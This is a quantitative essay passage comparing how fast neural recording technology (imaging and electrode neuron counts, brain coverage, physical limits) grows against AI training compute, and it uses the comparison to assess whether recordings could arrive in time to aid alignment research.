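| Recording | Neurons at once | Samples per neuron per second (at most 200) | Information rate per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish, voltage imaging, 2026 | 19,039 | 200 | 3.8 million |
| Mouse, light beads, larger block | about 1,000,000 | 2 | 2 million |
| Mouse, light beads, smaller block | 207,030 | 4.7 | 1 million |
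| Electrodes, example above | 2,000 | 200 | 400,000 |
| Mouse, FlatMux voltage imaging | 180 | 200 | 36,000 |

The zebrafish recording has the highest information rate, with about a fiftieth as many neurons as the largest mouse imaging recording. In mice, voltage imaging still has less than a tenth of the information rate of the electrode example. Its advantages are that it shows where each neuron is and can detect voltage changes too small to cause a spike.

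### Recording length, movement and chemistry

Zanichelli and colleagues point out that their information rate doesn't account for how long a recording lasts. Wang and colleagues filmed most of their fish for 35 seconds at a time. They also made one continuous 200-second film, but the indicator lost half its brightness after about 210 seconds. The recording of 207,030 mouse neurons ran for nine minutes. Multiplying rate by time gives about 130 million samples for 35 seconds of the best fish recording and about 530 million for the mouse recording, which reverses their order in the table. An hour-long electrode recording of 2,000 neurons would give 1.4 billion, more than either. In every species Zanichelli and colleagues examined, the longest recordings are still at least a hundred times shorter than the animal's life.

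Most large recordings also restrict what the animal can do. Wang and colleagues held their fish in a gel and gave them a muscle relaxant, because tail movements had ruined the voltage signals. Researchers who film a mouse's brain at this scale usually hold its head still, although it can run on a treadmill. This matters for alignment because some of the abilities researchers hope to learn from, such as cooperation and coping with unfamiliar situations, are hard to study in an animal that can't go anywhere or meet another animal.

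Recordings of freely moving animals are smaller. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study in which researchers filmed about 60 crawling roundworms for 16 minutes each. They imaged about 150 neurons in the head, 1.7 times a second.

Neurons also influence one another through chemicals that calcium or voltage imaging doesn't show. The roundworm has only 300 neurons, but its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release as signals, with effects lasting from seconds to hours. In another study that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to activate the worm's neurons and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the worm's wiring diagram didn't predict, because some travelled outside the synapses, the junctions where neurons connect. Researchers have built glowing sensors for a few of the hundreds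 of such chemicals.

### How much of each brain researchers can record

Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain only if it captures more than 90% of the neurons at once. When they wrote in 2025, nobody had done that in any animal. The table combines their figures with the 2026 recordings.

| Animal | Method | Neurons at once | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | calcium imaging | about 150 | about 50% |
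| Larval zebrafish | calcium imaging | about 80,000 | about 80% |
| Larval zebrafish | voltage imaging | up to 19,039 | up to about 25% |
| Fruit fly | calcium imaging | tens of thousands | above 10% |
| Mouse | calcium imaging | about 1,000,000 | 1.4% |
| Mouse | electrodes | 1,139 on average | 0.0016% |
| Mouse | voltage imaging | 180 | 0.0003% |
| Human | electrodes | up to about 100 | 0.0000001% |

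The zebrafish figure has barely changed in more than a decade. Urai and colleagues trace the 80% to a 2013 experiment, and Zanichelli and colleagues gave the same share in 2025. The roundworm has far fewer neurons, but its body bends as it crawls, which makes each neuron hard to follow from frame to frame.

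## How fast AI training compute grows

Neuroscientists publish how many neurons they record, but AI companies often keep their models' training compute secret. The five-month doubling time is therefore based partly on outsiders' estimates from what the companies do disclose.

### Estimating compute from the outside

An outsider who knows the size of a model and the amount of training data can count the operations. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the data, a language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each. That gives

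training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token that the developer uses twice counts twice. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and then only that fraction counts.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed and the training time, then corrects for utilisation, the share of that speed the chips reach. Chips often wait for data, so utilisation in large training runs is typically 30% to 50%, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills its database of models. One of its examples is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI disclosed that training took the equivalent of one V100 chip working for about 2,500 days. A V100 can do 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, so at 30% utilisation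 the total is 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The two methods can agree closely. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as *AI and Compute*, applied both to AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Counting operations gave 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, and the estimate from training time, five to six days on two graphics chips, was about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP.

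Both methods may fail for the most secretive developers. Epoch AI can then estimate a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Anyone studying whether compute improves performance has to leave these estimates out, because making them requires assuming that it does.

Epoch AI gives each estimate a confidence label. "Confident" means the true value is probably within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-4 (2023) is labeled "Speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports of the model's hardware and training time. The central figure is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the range is about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

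Errors this large matter less for the growth rate, because they partly cancel out across many models and the total growth is so large. If the 10,000-fold increase since 2020 were wrong by a factor of three, the yearly growth would be 4.1× or 6.1× instead of 5×. Epoch AI gives nearly the same range, 4× to 6×, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. Errors in the same direction would not cancel, for example if outsiders consistently underestimated the compute used to train the newest and most secret models.

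### How the growth estimate has changed

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found much faster growth, with training compute doubling every 3.4 months from 2012. Its headline figure was a 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

That headline figure depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI's table of models gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, only about 1,400 times as much as AlexNet. Most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating games to learn from, so the lower figure presumably excludes the simulations. Growth in those years was still fast without AlphaGo Zero. The same table gives 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP for GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, which is 14,000 times AlexNet's compute four years earlier, or growth of about 11× a year.

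*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's earlier analysis. It found that training compute doubled every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022. It treats a small group of very large models, beginning in late 2015, as a separate trend. These models used about a hundred times more compute than ordinary ones, and their compute doubled about every ten months. The paper argues that OpenAI's growth estimate was too high because it fitted one line to both groups. When a sample begins with ordinary models and ends with very large ones, the jump in compute between the groups looks like rapid growth.

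Sevilla and colleagues weren't confident in that division, and a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, with three times as many compute estimates, dropped it. The analysis defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute at their release. Their training compute had grown 5.3× a year since 2010, but only 4.2× a year after 2018. One tentative explanation is that early developers used far less computing power than they could get, so they could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Training compute for language models grew faster, at 9.5× a year from 2017, because they started small. The largest language models caught up with the rest of the field around 2020, and their growth slowed to about 5× a year.

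| Estimate | Models covered | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 systems, 2012 to 2018 | about 11× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | all systems, 2010 to 2022 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | very large models, 2015 to 2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | ten largest models, after 2018 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | ten largest language models, after mid-2020 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |
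| Epoch AI, November 2026 | five largest language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

Apart from those for the small group of very large models, all but one of the estimates since 2022 fall between 4× and 5× a year. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gets 3.5× from a line through twelve models chosen as representative. The first and last of those models, at roughly 10^17 FLOP in 2012 and 3 × 10^26 in 2026, imply growth of 4.7× a year, so the choice of models in between must affect the result considerably.

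The most recent part of the trend is the least certain, because data on closed models are limited after early 2025 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). The largest known run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 used in May 2020, or growth of 4.2× a year. If compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4, the largest runs of December 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

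### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Epoch AI estimated that since 2018 the number of chips in the largest training runs has grown 1.69× a year, the length of the runs 1.53×, and the speed of each chip 1.41×. Multiplied together, these give 3.6× a year, which is below the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly because developers don't disclose all three numbers for every model. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest.

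The growth can also be split by money. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training is rising 3.5× a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys is rising 1.49× a year, a doubling every 1.7 years. The product is

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

which is close to the measured 5×. The match is partly luck, since the chip figure covers only the years since 2023, and prices hardly improved until mid-2024. With an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 1.35× for price-performance, the product would be 4.7.

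Spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale (ln 3.5 / ln 5.2 = 0.76). If developers kept their training budgets flat, compute would double only every 1.7 years as chips improved. Sevilla and colleagues found about the same pace for the decades before 2010.

Budgets can't grow at this rate for long. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. If that cost grew 3.5× a year for five years, a single run would cost about $260 billion in 2030.

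### Signs of slowing

Longer training runs are likely to be the first source of growth to stop. Chips and algorithms keep improving during a long run, so a rival who starts later can finish with a better model for the same money. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making sense for this reason. The largest language-model runs have been getting 1.4× longer each year since 2020, and would reach that limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×, a doubling every six and a half months, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

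The supply of chips is growing more slowly than that. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023, but has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, though it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the computing power behind the largest run grows 3.6× a year while supply grows 2.5×, the run's share of the world's AI chips doubles about every two years.

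Developers can keep increasing their share of the world's AI computing power for a while. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips, measured by computing power, at the end of 2025. If two companies started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple from there would require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, so such growth would be affordable only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

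Electricity and chip production look less likely to limit growth before 2030. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and that planned construction in the United States can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. It also says that manufacturers could produce enough chips by 2030 for a run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, while current trends would lead to a run 10,000 times the size. But a 10,000× increase over the seven years from 2023 is growth of only 3.7× a year. At 5× a year, the increase would be 78,000×, close to the 100,000× that chip production could support.

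The leading companies show little sign of slowing their purchases of compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that spending on compute was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. If each dollar also buys 1.49× as much computing power as the year before, their total compute is growing about 6× and 4.5× a year. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year. That is close to the 3.6× a year that the largest training runs need if they also keep getting longer.

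Projections that include these limits mostly put the slowdown between 2028 and the early 2030s. In the middle scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), training compute grows 4.6× a year until 2030, when the largest cluster of chips costs $200 billion. Investment then grows only 20% a year. If chips keep improving at today's rate, training compute would then double about every 14 months. In a pessimistic scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion because AI disappoints and companies only finish the clusters they have already begun.

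*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply that compute growth will continue at about its past rate until 2028 and then slow. In their model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete, so a slowdown would delay advanced AI.

### What training compute leaves out

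Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that they have cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, with a range from 2 to 6, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5. If training compute grows 5× a year and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful, effective compute grows 15× a year, doubling about every three months. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If so, slower growth in compute would eventually slow algorithmic progress too.

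Those experiments don't appear in the training figures, which cover only the run that produces the finished model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models made up about 10% of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest of the spending went to experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

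The models with the most training compute aren't always the best. In 2024 developers found that they could make models much better at reasoning by using more compute for post-training, the stage that follows the main run on large amounts of text. Post-training had usually taken about a hundredth as much compute as the main run, so developers could expand it several times over without adding much to the total. Epoch AI concludes that this is why OpenAI could release GPT-5 in 2025 with less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still get better results on many tasks. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5× a year would have meant about 56 times as much.

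Companies also use compute to run finished models, which can give better answers when they work through a problem at length. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. In 2025, roughly half of it went to serving users. If final training runs still used a tenth of research compute that year, they took about 5% of the company's total.

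## Whether the two growth rates can be compared

Differences in yearly growth widen as they compound. On the oldest estimate, the electrode count doubles in seven years, while training compute grows about 78,000-fold in the same period.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth in seven years | Doublings in seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, leading language models | 5× | 78,000× | 16.3 |
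| Training compute, if spending stayed constant | 1.49× | 16× | 4.0 |
| Neurons imaged at once, fitted trend | 1.54× | 21× | 4.4 |
| Neurons imaged at once, average since 2008 | 1.41× | 11× | 3.5 |
| Information rate of the best recordings | 1.31× | 6.5× | 2.7 |
| Neurons recorded at once with electrodes, doubling every 5.2 years | 1.14× | 2.5× | 1.3 |
| Neurons recorded at once with electrodes, doubling every 7 years | 1.10× | 2× | 1 |

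The 78,000× figure is rough, because compounding magnifies any error in the yearly rate. Over seven years, Epoch AI's range of 4× to 6× a year gives 16,000× to 280,000×. The figure also describes the recent past better than the next seven years, because continued growth at this rate would require the cost of the largest training runs to keep rising 3.5× a year.

No plausible correction to these rates closes the gap. But the table compares quantities of different kinds, so it isn't obvious what the gap means.

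### What money buys

Training compute is an input that developers buy. A company that doubles its chips roughly doubles its compute, and it knows the total in advance. But a neuron count is the result of an experiment, and it can vary widely even with similar equipment. In monkeys, probes of nearly the same design have picked up anywhere from 54 to 446 neurons.

Much of the gap could therefore reflect rising AI budgets rather than better technology. Rising budgets account for about three quarters of the recent growth in training compute. Even if the cost of chips and energy for frontier training runs rose only 2.4× a year, as Epoch AI estimated earlier, that increase would account for about 60% of the growth after 2018.

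Measuring how much more compute a fixed budget buys each year removes the effect of spending. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. This ratio grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Imaging counts grew 54% a year on the fitted trend and 41% on the slower average since 2008. Both figures fall inside the interval, so at constant spending compute grows about as fast as imaging counts. Electrode counts grow much more slowly, at 10% to 14% a year.

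On a logarithmic scale, spending explains the whole gap between compute and imaging. For electrodes at the 5.2-year doubling time, its share is

(ln 5 − ln 1.49) / (ln 5 − ln 1.14) = 0.82

or about four fifths.

The 49% comes from only three years of uneven growth, but a longer comparison gives the same average. Nvidia's GB300, first sold in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's P100 was in 2016, which is also growth of 49% a year. A more serious problem is that Epoch AI's performance measure counts an operation on 8-bit numbers as half an operation on 16-bit numbers, whereas training compute counts each as one operation. Developers who switched to shorter numbers therefore got more FLOP for their money than the 49% implies.

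Recording budgets weren't constant either. The BRAIN Initiative, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health, funds new recording tools along with much other brain research. Its budget rose from $620 million in 2022 to $680 million in 2023, then fell to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025, according to its *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. The 2026 budget is $429 million, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* (2026). Nearly half of that comes from a law whose funding The Transmitter says will end after this fiscal year.

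If laboratories spent more on large recordings as the counts rose, then growth at constant spending was slower than the table shows, and compute would be ahead of imaging even on equal budgets. Without figures for what the largest recordings cost, any estimate of how much slower is a guess. But the correction is probably small compared with the one for AI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, less than the BRAIN Initiative's budget that year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is more than 20 times the BRAIN Initiative's budget for the whole year.

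It's also doubtful that more money would increase the number of neurons recorded at once the way it increases compute. Recording equipment is cheap by comparison. Imec's order form, *Request For Quotation Neuropixels 2.0*, lists a box of five four-shank probes at €8,250, so twenty probes would cost €33,000. The system that collects their data costs €3,600. The difficulty is getting all the probes into one small brain. Jason Chung had to plan for 18 hours of surgery to implant 16 probes in a rat.

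The price of a channel also hasn't fallen the way the price of computing has. Imec planned to sell the original Neuropixels probe for about €1,000. A Neuropixels 2.0 probe costs €1,500 to €1,650 and still reads 384 channels, though users can choose them from many more recording sites.

Extra money can buy more animals. The International Brain Laboratory began with 21 research groups and £10 million from the Simons Foundation and Wellcome, which was more than $13 million over five years, according to Scientific American's *Researchers Unite in Quest for “Standard Model” of the Brain*. Neuroscience News' *New Brain Map Shows How Decisions Emerge Across the Brain* reports that the recordings for the laboratory's map of the mouse brain came from 699 probes in 12 laboratories. Dividing the founding grant by the map's 621,733 neurons gives about $21 a neuron, which is too low if the project needed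 later grants. Twice the money might have paid for twice as many mice, but it would not have raised the number of neurons recorded at once in any of them.

The pooled total is more comparable to training compute than the simultaneous count is, because the pooled total and training compute both grow roughly in proportion to spending. For some research, the pooled total is also the more relevant number. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the mouse visual cortex on recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice, though the average session recorded only about 7,100.

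The constant-spending comparison doesn't seem to answer the argument that recordings will come too late, to the extent that this argument is about dates. AI companies do spend the money, and a model is just as capable, and arrives on the same date, whether its compute came from a bigger budget or better chips. The comparison only counts against the further idea that brain recording is an unusually stagnant technology. That idea is wrong for imaging, which has kept pace with computer chips, but has some truth for electrodes.

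### What each doubling is worth

Training a model with 78,000 times as much compute makes it less than 78,000 times as useful. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while training compute has grown exponentially. Neural recordings seem to have similarly diminishing returns. Mineault and colleagues conclude that exponential growth in the number of channels should bring only linear improvements in predicting neural activity.

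If every doubling brings the same gain, the number of doublings is a better guide to progress than the growth in size. Over seven years, compute's growth factor is about 3,800 times that of imaging counts, but compute has fewer than four times as many doublings. For electrodes, with a doubling time of 5.2 years, the corresponding ratios are about 31,000 and 12.

Those are still large leads, but they could be misleading in either direction, because a doubling of compute may not be worth the same as a doubling of neurons. Even within AI, the value of a doubling varies. Training compute doubles about 2.3 times a year, so a rise of 14 index points a year is about 6 points per doubling. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year, or 2.6 per doubling if compute grew at the same rate. Most of the difference presumably comes from the new training methods. There is also no way to convert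 index points into the accuracy with which a model predicts neurons.

Each doubling of recorded data may also bring a smaller gain than the last. *iBrain* (2026) describes a model trained on electrode recordings, some of single neurons and some of the combined signals of many. Its developers increased the training data from 500 hours to 7,160, a little under four doublings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, the model's score rose from 0.882 to 0.914 on one test and from 0.887 to 0.903 on another, with smaller gains after 2,000 hours. The developers suspect that hours from the same subject and session are largely repetitive. If so, recording more subjects doing more varied tasks would help more than making longer recordings. The experiment didn't vary the number of neurons recorded at once, so it provides little evidence about how much recording more of them would help.

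For the mouse visual cortex, at least, data seem to be a tighter limit than compute, so growth in AI compute wouldn't make up for the shortage of recordings. In experiments by Willeke and colleagues, models with more than 80 million parameters predicted neural activity hardly any better than smaller ones, while adding recordings kept improving the predictions. Compute is also in short supply. *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity*, an essay in The Transmitter on large AI models for neuroscience, lists computing resources among the field's main needs and says that training at the largest scale is beyond the means of any single academic laboratory.

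Willeke and colleagues also note that small improvements in language models have sometimes led to qualitatively new abilities, and they suggest that richer recordings might do the same for models of the brain. This is only an analogy so far. If it holds, the right comparison is how far each field is from the point where something new becomes possible, rather than the average gain per doubling.

### Growth rates and thresholds

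The argument that recordings will come too late is about the order of two dates. One is when recordings become large enough for a finding that helps alignment, and the other is when developers build advanced AI. How long a growing quantity takes to reach a threshold depends on its doubling time T and on the factor K by which it still has to grow:

time = T × log2 K

A slow quantity can therefore arrive first if it has only a short way to go. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a finding requires recording 2,000 neurons at once with electrodes and that the best laboratories can record 1,500. Suppose also that advanced AI requires 1,000 times as much training compute as today's largest run. Then the waits are:

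Recordings: 5.2 years × log2 (2,000 / 1,500) = 2.2 years

Compute: 5.2 months × log2 1,000 = 52 months, or 4.3 years

The recordings are ready about two years before advanced AI, even though compute doubles twelve times as fast. If the finding requires 10,000 neurons instead, and the growth rates stay the same, the recordings take 14 years and arrive about ten years too late.

The example leaves out improvements in algorithms. If these make effective compute grow 15× a year, the 1,000-fold increase takes about 2.6 years, and the recordings in the first case are ready only five months before that. This may not leave enough time to use them.

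Laboratories may already be able to record enough neurons for some useful experiments. The timing of those experiments depends on how soon someone does the work, not on further growth in the number of neurons recorded.

Neuron counts also have a ceiling, which is the number of neurons in the brain. Calcium imaging already captures about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, so that count can grow by only another quarter. This partly explains why it has barely grown since 2013, while training compute has grown much faster. Training compute has no comparable ceiling, although budgets and chip supply limit it in practice.

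The argument's fourth premise, that useful findings need far larger recordings than any that exist, already deals with thresholds. The argument therefore depends mainly on that premise, and the growth rates only help to estimate which increases in recording size would come too late. Electrode counts take twelve times as long to double as training compute, so when compute grows by a factor of K, electrode counts grow by a factor of K^(1/12). If advanced AI needs 1,000 times today's training compute, electrode counts will have grown only 1.8-fold when it arrives, and imaging counts about 6.5-fold. If it needs a million times as much, the factors are 3.2 and 42. Findings that need larger increases than these will come too late unless the trends change.

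The trends may well change, since AI budgets can't keep growing at their current rate. If spending on the largest runs stopped growing today and compute rose only 1.49× a year, a 1,000-fold increase would take about 17 years instead of 4.3. Electrode counts would grow tenfold in those 17 years.

If we know how much more compute advanced AI needs, we can use the ratio of the two growth rates to calculate a limit on how much larger neural recordings can become before advanced AI arrives. We can't tell from the ratio whether a particular finding falls within that limit, because that depends on how many neurons the finding requires.

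## When recordings could cover a whole brain

No finding could require recording more than every neuron in the brain. Most proposals for alignment research would need fewer, but emulating a brain might need nearly all of them. The wait for a complete recording is therefore the longest the argument could rely on.

The time until recordings could cover a whole brain is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. For electrodes, a generous starting count is 5,000 neurons, more than four times the average that Chang and colleagues recorded in mice. A mouse brain has 14,000 times as many neurons, so electrodes would need 13.8 doublings to cover it, and 24 to cover a human brain. Imaging has already recorded a million neurons in a mouse, so it would need 6.1 doublings to cover a whole mouse brain and 16.4 to cover a human one.

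| Method and doubling time | Wait for a mouse brain (70 million neurons) | Wait for a human brain (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, 7 years | 96 years | 168 years |
| Electrodes, 5.2 years | 72 years | 125 years |
| Imaging, 2 years | 12 years | 33 years |
| Imaging, 1.6 years | 10 years | 26 years |

Starting from the 1,139 neurons that Chang and colleagues recorded would add 11 to 15 years to the electrode figures. Recording only a tenth of the brain would take 17 fewer years at the 5.2-year doubling time. Both changes matter much less than the assumption that the doubling time will hold for decades. The imaging figures for humans are also less reliable than they look, because they start from a million neurons in a mouse, and nobody can yet image single neurons in a living person.

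Most published projections fall well short of a whole brain. Mineault and colleagues forecast that by 2035 electrodes will record 10,000 neurons and imaging will record 10 million, a seventh of a mouse's brain. For imaging, growing from today's one million would require doubling every two and a half years, so the forecast is more cautious than their own fitted trend, which doubles every 1.6 years. At the slower pace, imaging would cover a whole mouse brain in about 2042.

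Mineault's 2021 fit, in which growth accelerates, projects that electrodes will record a million neurons around 2045, which is only 1.4% of a mouse's brain. If the number of neurons recorded doubled every 5.2 years instead, reaching a million would take until about 2077. To get there by 2045, the number would have to double in under two years on average from now on. Mineault acknowledged that the projection ignores any limit on what electrodes can do.

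Sumner Norman, in the LessWrong comment that contains a rough version of the whole argument, gave much earlier dates for electrodes: 2030 for a mouse brain and 2104 for a human one. He assumed a start of 10,000 neurons, a doubling time of 7.4 years, and round totals of 10^8 neurons for the mouse and 10^11 for the human. Those assumptions give

Mouse: 7.4 years × log2 (10^8 / 10^4) = 98 years

H: 7.4 years × log2 (10^11 / 10^4) = 172 years

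or about 2121 and 2195, counting from 2023. The 74 years between his two dates are right for a thousandfold increase, so the mistake is probably in the date for the mouse. Recording 10^8 neurons in 2030 would have required about 50 million in 2023. The slip doesn't affect Norman's main point, which was that electrodes can't scale to a whole brain at all, because they destroy too many neurons on the way in.

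### How far light reaches

All these dates assume that the next doubling is no harder than the last. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) examined that assumption by estimating what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain a thousand times a second. The group included Kording and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. They called their estimates first approximations, and some of the numbers are guesses, but most later discussions start from them.

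The main obstacle for imaging is that tissue scatters light. Visible and near-infrared light travels only 25 to 200 micrometres, on average, before tissue deflects it. Ordinary microscopes can therefore image a few hundred micrometres into a brain, and two-photon microscopes a little over a millimetre. If scattering cuts the focused light to 37% every 200 micrometres, the figure used earlier for the light beads microscope, 0.7% of it is left at a depth of one millimetre and one part in 22,000 at two millimetres.

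Mouse cortex is about 1.2 millimetres thick, so a two-photon microscope can reach most of it. But the neocortex holds only about eight million of the mouse's 70 million neurons, and most of the others lie too deep. A human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's, and much of it is centimetres from the surface. Depth isn't a problem in the translucent zebrafish larvae that Wang and colleagues filmed.

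*Multiregion neuronal activity*, a review, suggests building several identical optical paths, each filming a neighbouring block of a million neurons. Together they could sample most of the mouse cortex, though still at only about two frames a second. By neuron count, eight blocks would be enough, and they would supply three of the 6.1 doublings between today's recordings and a whole mouse brain without any new physics. The remaining roughly three doublings would have to come from tissue that light barely reaches.

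Better microscopes extend the range slowly, because the loss compounds with depth. Rockefeller University's *optical neuronal imaging at single-cell resolution* describes a system that images deeper and is 250 times as efficient as conventional ones of its kind. If a microscope could put 250 times as much light into the focus, it would gain only

200 micrometres × ln 250 = 1.1 millimetres

of depth at the scattering length above. Infrared light of some wavelengths scatters less, so the real gain could be larger, but no plausible gain of this sort reaches the middle of a human brain.

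Marblestone and colleagues list several ways to get around scattering. Chemists could develop indicators that both absorb and emit infrared light. Engineers could measure how the tissue scatters a beam and shape the beam to cancel the effect, but they would have to keep adjusting it as living tissue moves, perhaps faster than the microscope takes frames. Experimenters could also implant tiny light sources and detectors close to the neurons, but imaging would then lose its main advantage over electrodes, that the hardware stays outside the brain.

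Methods that pass through the skull lack the resolution to pick out single neurons. Magnetic resonance imaging already covers a whole human brain, but the drift of water molecules limits it to details of about 40 micrometres, according to Marblestone and colleagues. Neurons in mouse cortex are about 22 micrometres apart. Ultrasound would need a frequency of around 100 megahertz to pick out single cells, and bone and brain tissue may absorb too much of it at that frequency.

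### What electrodes destroy

Electrodes work at any depth, but each one detects only the neurons right around it. The voltage from a spike falls to 37% of its strength about every 28 micrometres. Next to the electrode it is at most about 100 times the background noise, so it sinks into the noise at a distance of

28 micrometres × ln 100 = 130 micrometres

With that range, about 130,000 recording sites could pick up every neuron in a mouse brain. But each site would have about 800 neurons in range, and software would have to tell them apart. Marblestone and colleagues treated the electrode as a noisy communication channel and calculated how much information its voltage trace could carry. For the 400 most distant neurons, the limit was about 40,000 bits a second. Timing every spike to a millisecond takes 1,000 bits a second per neuron, or 400,000 for all 400. Compression could in principle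 close the gap, but only barely, because most neurons are silent most of the time.

They settled on about 100 neurons per site as a rough limit for spike sorting, which means a mouse brain would need 750,000 sites. They thought existing software could manage about ten neurons per site at best, which would raise the number to 7.5 million. Actual experiments record far fewer neurons per channel. Chang and colleagues used 2.7 channels for every neuron they recorded, and at that ratio a mouse brain would need about 190 million channels.

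Marblestone and colleagues allowed the hardware to displace 1% of the brain. 7.5 million wires would fit within that limit if each were 0.4 micrometres thick, but getting them into the tissue is harder.

In 2019, David Kleinfeld, a physicist and neurobiologist, and his colleagues worked through the mechanical, electrical and thermal constraints on recording with electrodes. According to UC San Diego's *Wired to Think*, they concluded that electrodes could record all, or at least a large majority, of the neurons in the cortex of a rodent or small primate. Their design is a grid of slender diamond needles, each carrying many electrodes, with the leads and insulation in thin layers around the diamond. The materials and manufacturing methods already exist, although probe makers don't normally use them. Recording from the brainstem and spinal cord of a moving animal would still require better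 flexible electrodes. Even if the design works perfectly, it would cover only the cortex, which contains about a ninth of a mouse's neurons.

Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, reviewed existing probes and reached the opposite conclusion. One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds about 92,000 neurons. Recent experiments can separate at most about three neurons per electrode, so recording every neuron in that cube would take about 30,700 electrodes. Those would fit on 608 shanks of 50 electrodes each, but each shank could be at most 4.6 micrometres thick if together they were to displace only 1% of the tissue.

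That is about the thickness at which a shank buckles when someone pushes it into the brain. Bending stiffness is proportional to the fourth power of the diameter, so a shank half as thick is only a sixteenth as stiff. Engineers can make flexible probes much thinner, but they have to insert each one attached to a stiff wire, which does the damage, and then pull the wire out. Even with diamond, they have not matched the smallest insertion wounds on record, about 50 square micrometres.

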